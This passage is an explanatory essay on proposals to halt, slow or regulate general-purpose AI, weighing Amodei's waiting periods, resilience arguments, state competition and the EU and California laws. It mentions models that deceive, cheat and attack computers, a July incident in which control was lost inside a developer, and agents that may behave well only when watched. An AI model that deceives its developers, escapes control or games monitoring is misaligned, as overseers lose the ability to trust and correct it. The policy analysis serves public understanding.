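The case for a halt relies more on the companies' own warnings, such as Amodei's estimate of a one-in-four chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". Such statements show that the people building AI take the danger seriously, but not how large it is, because there is no record of past cases from which to calculate the odds. An order would also bind only the companies in the lawsuit, and foreign developers could continue.

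### Slowing down

Amodei opposes a halt but wants slower progress. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for anyone to learn much from studying how they might go wrong. He compares studying them to doing psychology experiments on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers could use an extra year or two to learn how to prevent this.

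Two things persuaded Amodei to call for slower development in September. The first was the July attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The second was recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their successors, which then help build still better ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

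Some academics doubt that this is dangerous. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, saying that the big companies were jumping on a "hype train". METR's finding makes it hard to dismiss self-improvement as hype, but development at twice the speed is still far from a runaway process.

In September Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and that democratic countries coordinate limits on the pace of progress and then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. In November Amodei proposed an American law that would also require risk assessments and independent tests. The government could block a dangerous model, even one meant only for a company's internal use, but it would have to follow a defined process, which would address the main complaint about the June export controls.

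The law would also require companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. This pause in the cycle of self-improvement would give people time to examine each model before it influences its successor.

Anthropic will wait 14 days as an experiment. It has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and in that time found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) uses a computer model of AI progress to estimate what such delays would achieve.

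| Measure | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

In Lifland's model, the six-week training delay results in only two or three days of lost time, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. All these figures are very uncertain, but if they are roughly right, the 14-day wait is mainly useful as practice for a longer one. However, the estimate of lost time does not count the security repairs, which were a real benefit of the training delay.

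In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds Anthropic's offer to slow down absurdly small. He compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who has to stop rather than slow to 85 km/h. The comparison is persuasive if nobody can see the edge. Amodei thinks researchers can learn where the edge is by studying current models. If he is right, slowing down is reasonable as long as the car can still stop in time.

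### Resilience instead of limits

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight Institute essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case against treating AI as a special danger. They contrast AI with nuclear weapons and expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them. Hospitals, banks and airlines have similar reasons to adopt AI slowly, and their caution gives everyone else time to adapt.

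Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend making society more resilient to harm from any source. Securing hospital computers, for instance, protects them against criminals, foreign spies and runaway AI agents. Limits on who may build AI can fail completely if one developer evades them, and they leave society dependent on a few companies whose mistakes affect everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor see controlling AI as largely an engineering problem that companies can address with familiar methods, such as restricting what a program may do and monitoring it.

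The July attack is a problem for this view. It happened inside a developer's own systems, so slow adoption elsewhere gave no protection, and the familiar methods failed at one of the world's leading AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the damage was small and that the lesson is to secure test environments better, which is a fair reading of a single incident. The disagreement is about whether later failures will stay small enough for people to recover and learn from them. Resilience is worth having either way, and supporters of limits rarely oppose it.

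### The benefits of general-purpose AI

A delay also leads to deaths if it holds up medical research. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose advanced AI would save a million lives a year, and a limit would delay it by one year but reduce the chance of a disaster that would kill a billion people. On average, the limit would save more lives than it lost only if it reduced that chance by more than 0.1 percentage points. Someone who expects a reduction of 1 point should accept the delay, and someone who expects 0.01 points should not. Nobody can measure such small differences, so both positions can seem reasonable.

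Aguirre replies that people can have most of the benefits without the most dangerous systems. AlphaFold supports this, since researchers have used it to predict the structures of more than 200 million proteins. King gives a reason for doubt. Predicting a structure is one step in research, and the next advances may come from systems that also choose the questions and run the experiments. Such a system might be safe if it were as narrow as Adam, but the more fields it had to combine, the closer it would come to the systems Aguirre wants to prevent.

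### Those who keep access

Limits on general-purpose AI may give more power to whoever is exempt from them. It can also be hard to find out why someone was excluded, as it was in June, when the US government chose who could use Mythos 5.

This objection is strong against keeping a powerful model for a small group, but much weaker against not building it. A cap on training that applied to every company and government would leave nobody with a secret advantage. Supporters of pacing should therefore care whether a company delays a model's release or its development. Anthropic may still have a better model than its customers do while it pauses general release, but it has no such model while it delays training.

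However, a cap gives great power to whoever enforces it. Aguirre acknowledges that it could look like nationalising computing power, because the state would have much control over how people use it, but he considers this far safer than the state taking over the most powerful AI itself. He also mentions the possibility of requiring several independent bodies to agree before a chip is switched off, which would reduce the danger of abuse.

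### Competition between states

Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Anthropic has described a future in which Chinese companies overtake American ones and authoritarian governments use the best models for repression. The Decoder calls an earlier Amodei essay "Cold War logic in AI clothing".

The argument is sound against a long pause by the United States alone. Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have recently trailed the best closed models in computer security by about four to seven months. This gap is only a rough guide to the American lead, but it is much longer than a 14-day wait or a six-week delay, and shorter than a two-year pause.

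Lifland agrees that slowing development for many years would require an agreement with China. He wants the United States to pause research as soon as possible to show that it is serious, then negotiate. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead. Aguirre adds that winning the race is worthless if nobody can control the resulting system. States have held back before without being forced to. For example, armies have not created genetically engineered soldiers, although this is probably possible.

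Much depends on whether each country could check what the other was doing. Chips are easier to track than software, and large data centres are hard to hide. But a government that believed superintelligence would decide the next war would have a strong incentive to cheat.

### Rules for developers that leave access open

The European Union and California have chosen a middle course. Their laws regulate the companies that develop the most powerful models but mostly let anyone use those models.

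Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation, respect copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. It places stricter duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. These developers must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Open-weight developers are exempt from some of the basic duties unless their model carries systemic risk.

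The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and, as a last resort, make it restrict or withdraw a model. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that the Commission can also change the threshold without a vote of the full Parliament. Aguirre objects that the Act exempts military AI, will be hard to enforce against American companies, and limits what developers offer in Europe but not what they build.

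California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also send California summaries of the risks from using their models internally, which matters because the July attack began inside a company. The law protects employees who report dangers and requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Some cases in which a model deceives its developer count as critical incidents, but losing control of a model counts only if someone is hurt or killed, so a repeat of the July attack might go unreported.

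These laws avoid many of the problems of restricting access. Students don't have to prove their identity, and officials don't choose which companies may use a model. But a developer could publish a weak plan, follow it faithfully and still build something it can't control. The laws are most useful for collecting evidence and exposing carelessness, and least useful if a single failure would be catastrophic.

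Amodei now wants Congress to go further while leaving states free to pass stricter laws. But a draft bill from Anthropic would set a high bar for blocking a model. The model would have to threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). SB 53 uses the same figures to define a catastrophic risk. New laws may also arrive late. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. The AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force.

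### What each side has to assume

To favour limiting general-purpose AI, someone needs to believe that developers may lose control of more capable models, that the results could be too severe to recover from, and that a limit would hold long enough to help. They don't need to think that AI is evil or that most users are dangerous. Opponents need only reject one of the three required beliefs, or believe that a limit would do more harm than it prevents, through lost benefits or abuse of power. Evidence could test several of these beliefs.

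| Belief | Who relies on it | Evidence that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Better models escape control more often | Supporters of limits | Incidents per million agent tasks, for each new model |
| AI is speeding up its own development | Supporters of waiting periods | Independent measurements inside companies |
| The best models will keep needing rare chips | Supporters of computing caps | The computing power needed for a fixed test score, each year |
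| Tools that don't act alone provide most of the benefits | Supporters of Tool AI and Scientist AI | Trials comparing scientists who have agents with scientists who have only predictive tools |
| Society can adapt quickly enough | Supporters of resilience | Repair times and damage from attacks as models improve |
| Rival states would cheat without being caught | Opponents of an international halt | Trial inspections of data centres and chips |

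The number of incidents would be the most informative of these, but it could be misleading, because it might fall either if agents became safer or if they became better at behaving well when watched. Companies would need to check which explanation was right, for example by examining a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour.

No experiment can safely show whether people could control a system far more capable than themselves, because the experiment itself would risk losing control. Evidence from weaker models can change estimates of that risk but can't settle how large it is. Even people who agreed on the estimate could disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Bengio and colleagues would put it on the AI companies, because a mistake might be irreversible. Narayanan and Kapoor would put more of it on those who want drastic limits, because such limits are certain to do harm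 and the harm they are meant to prevent is uncertain.
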